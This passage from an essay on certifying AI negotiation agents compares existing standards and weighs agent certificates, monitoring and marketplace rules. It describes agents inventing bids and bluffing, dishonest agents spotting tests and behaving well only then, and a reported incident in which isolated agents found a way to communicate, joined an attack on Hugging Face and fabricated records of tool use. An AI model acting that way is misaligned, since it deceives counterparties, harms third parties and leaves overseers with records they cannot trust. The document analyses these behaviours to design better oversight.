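Publishing results for each kind of buyer can invalidate them. One of the invented sellers in the earlier comparison took 45% of the surplus from tough buyers and 75% from soft ones. Anyone who read this would instruct their agent to be tough, and the seller's certified average of 60% would soon be wrong. It would therefore be sensible to publish the fields on lying and late payments but show the surplus share only to the marketplace or insurer. The manufacturer then couldn't publish the surplus share, which is probably the number it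 wants most.

### What existing schemes certify

ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, covers how an organization manages its AI systems, including who is responsible for them and how it assesses risks and corrects faults. A certified supplier has procedures that might uncover invented bids, but the certificate does not measure how its agent bargains.

The EU's AI Act deals more with behavior. Depp explains in *Certified Uncertain* that Article 55 requires providers of the general-purpose models with the greatest systemic risk to run and document evaluations and adversarial tests, and to report serious incidents. The EU's code of practice for these providers lists collusion and conflict with other AI systems among the tendencies they should consider. This is closer to the purchasing agent's question, but the duty falls on the model's developer. The supplier's scaffold may change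 the model's behavior, and the buyer does not receive a statement about the resulting agent.

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework is voluntary and does not lead to a certificate. Organizations that follow it govern, map, measure and manage risks throughout a system's use. They may accept a risk they find, so a supplier could follow the whole framework and accept that its agent sometimes bluffs.

AIUC's insurance-backed standard, AIUC-1, covers the security and reliability of agents. A test for hallucinations could catch some invented bids, since an invented bid is also a false statement. It would not show how the agent divides a surplus or responds to a late payment.

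### Certify the agent, watch it or certify the rules

People who accept this evidence can still disagree about what to build. The argument for scoped certificates is that the manufacturer has to choose a supplier anyway, and even an imperfect certificate can improve that choice. Suppose one selling agent in five invents bids in 2% of its negotiations and the others never do. Among agents that pass 300 tests without inventing a bid, fewer than one in 1,700 are dishonest. If a tenth of the dishonest agents recognize every test and behave well, the share rises to about one in 40, which is still eight times lower than if the manufacturer chose at random. These numbers depend on the assumptions, and the hardest to check is how many dishonest agents recognize the tests.

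Cherep, Singh and Maes (2025), in *Behavioral Systems Require Behavioral Tests*, support this approach with a different argument. They want researchers to study agents as behavioral scientists study people and animals, by observing them, systematically changing their circumstances and inferring their decision strategies from what they do. A good certificate would summarize the findings of such studies, most of which a single score would leave out.

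Depp, writing for the Committee for Justice, an American advocacy group, thinks certificates do more harm than good. They create false confidence because no finite set of tests covers every user, tool and interaction. A jury might mistake a certificate for a guarantee, and large companies can afford the process more easily than their smaller competitors. Depp cites the drug-manufacturing maxim that quality cannot be tested into a product, and wants checks to continue through design, deployment and use.

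Depp's main example is a cybersecurity test at OpenAI in July 2026. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation found a way to communicate, and some 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face. Outside investigators reviewed about 1,300 transcripts and found that about 7% contained fabricated records of tool use. They spent six days on site and used roughly $400,000 in donated computing credits, but their conclusions were still preliminary.

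The example also counts against relying on continuous checks alone, because monitoring depends on records, and these agents had falsified some of theirs. A marketplace should therefore keep its own copy of every message instead of relying on the supplier's logs. Monitoring also gives the manufacturer no information about a new supplier before its first order, which may be its only one. Depp's argument about competition is about government licenses and applies less to a voluntary certificate, although a dominant marketplace that required one could exclude small suppliers just as effectively.

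The third option is to certify the rules of the marketplace. A marketplace with 100 agents that each change every month would need 1,200 agent certificates a year, but only one for its escrow procedure. A tester can examine that procedure line by line, and it guarantees that a seller is paid only after inspection, even when nobody has tested the agents involved. It also doesn't matter whether an agent recognizes a test, as long as the rule is enforced the same way every time.

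This is the strongest of the three positions for deliveries and payments, where an inspector can establish what happened, but it is weaker for the negotiation itself. Different agents also respond differently to the same rule, as the experiments with revealed reservation prices showed. To certify the effects of such a rule, and not just its text, a marketplace would have to test it with the agents that trade there and test again as those agents change.
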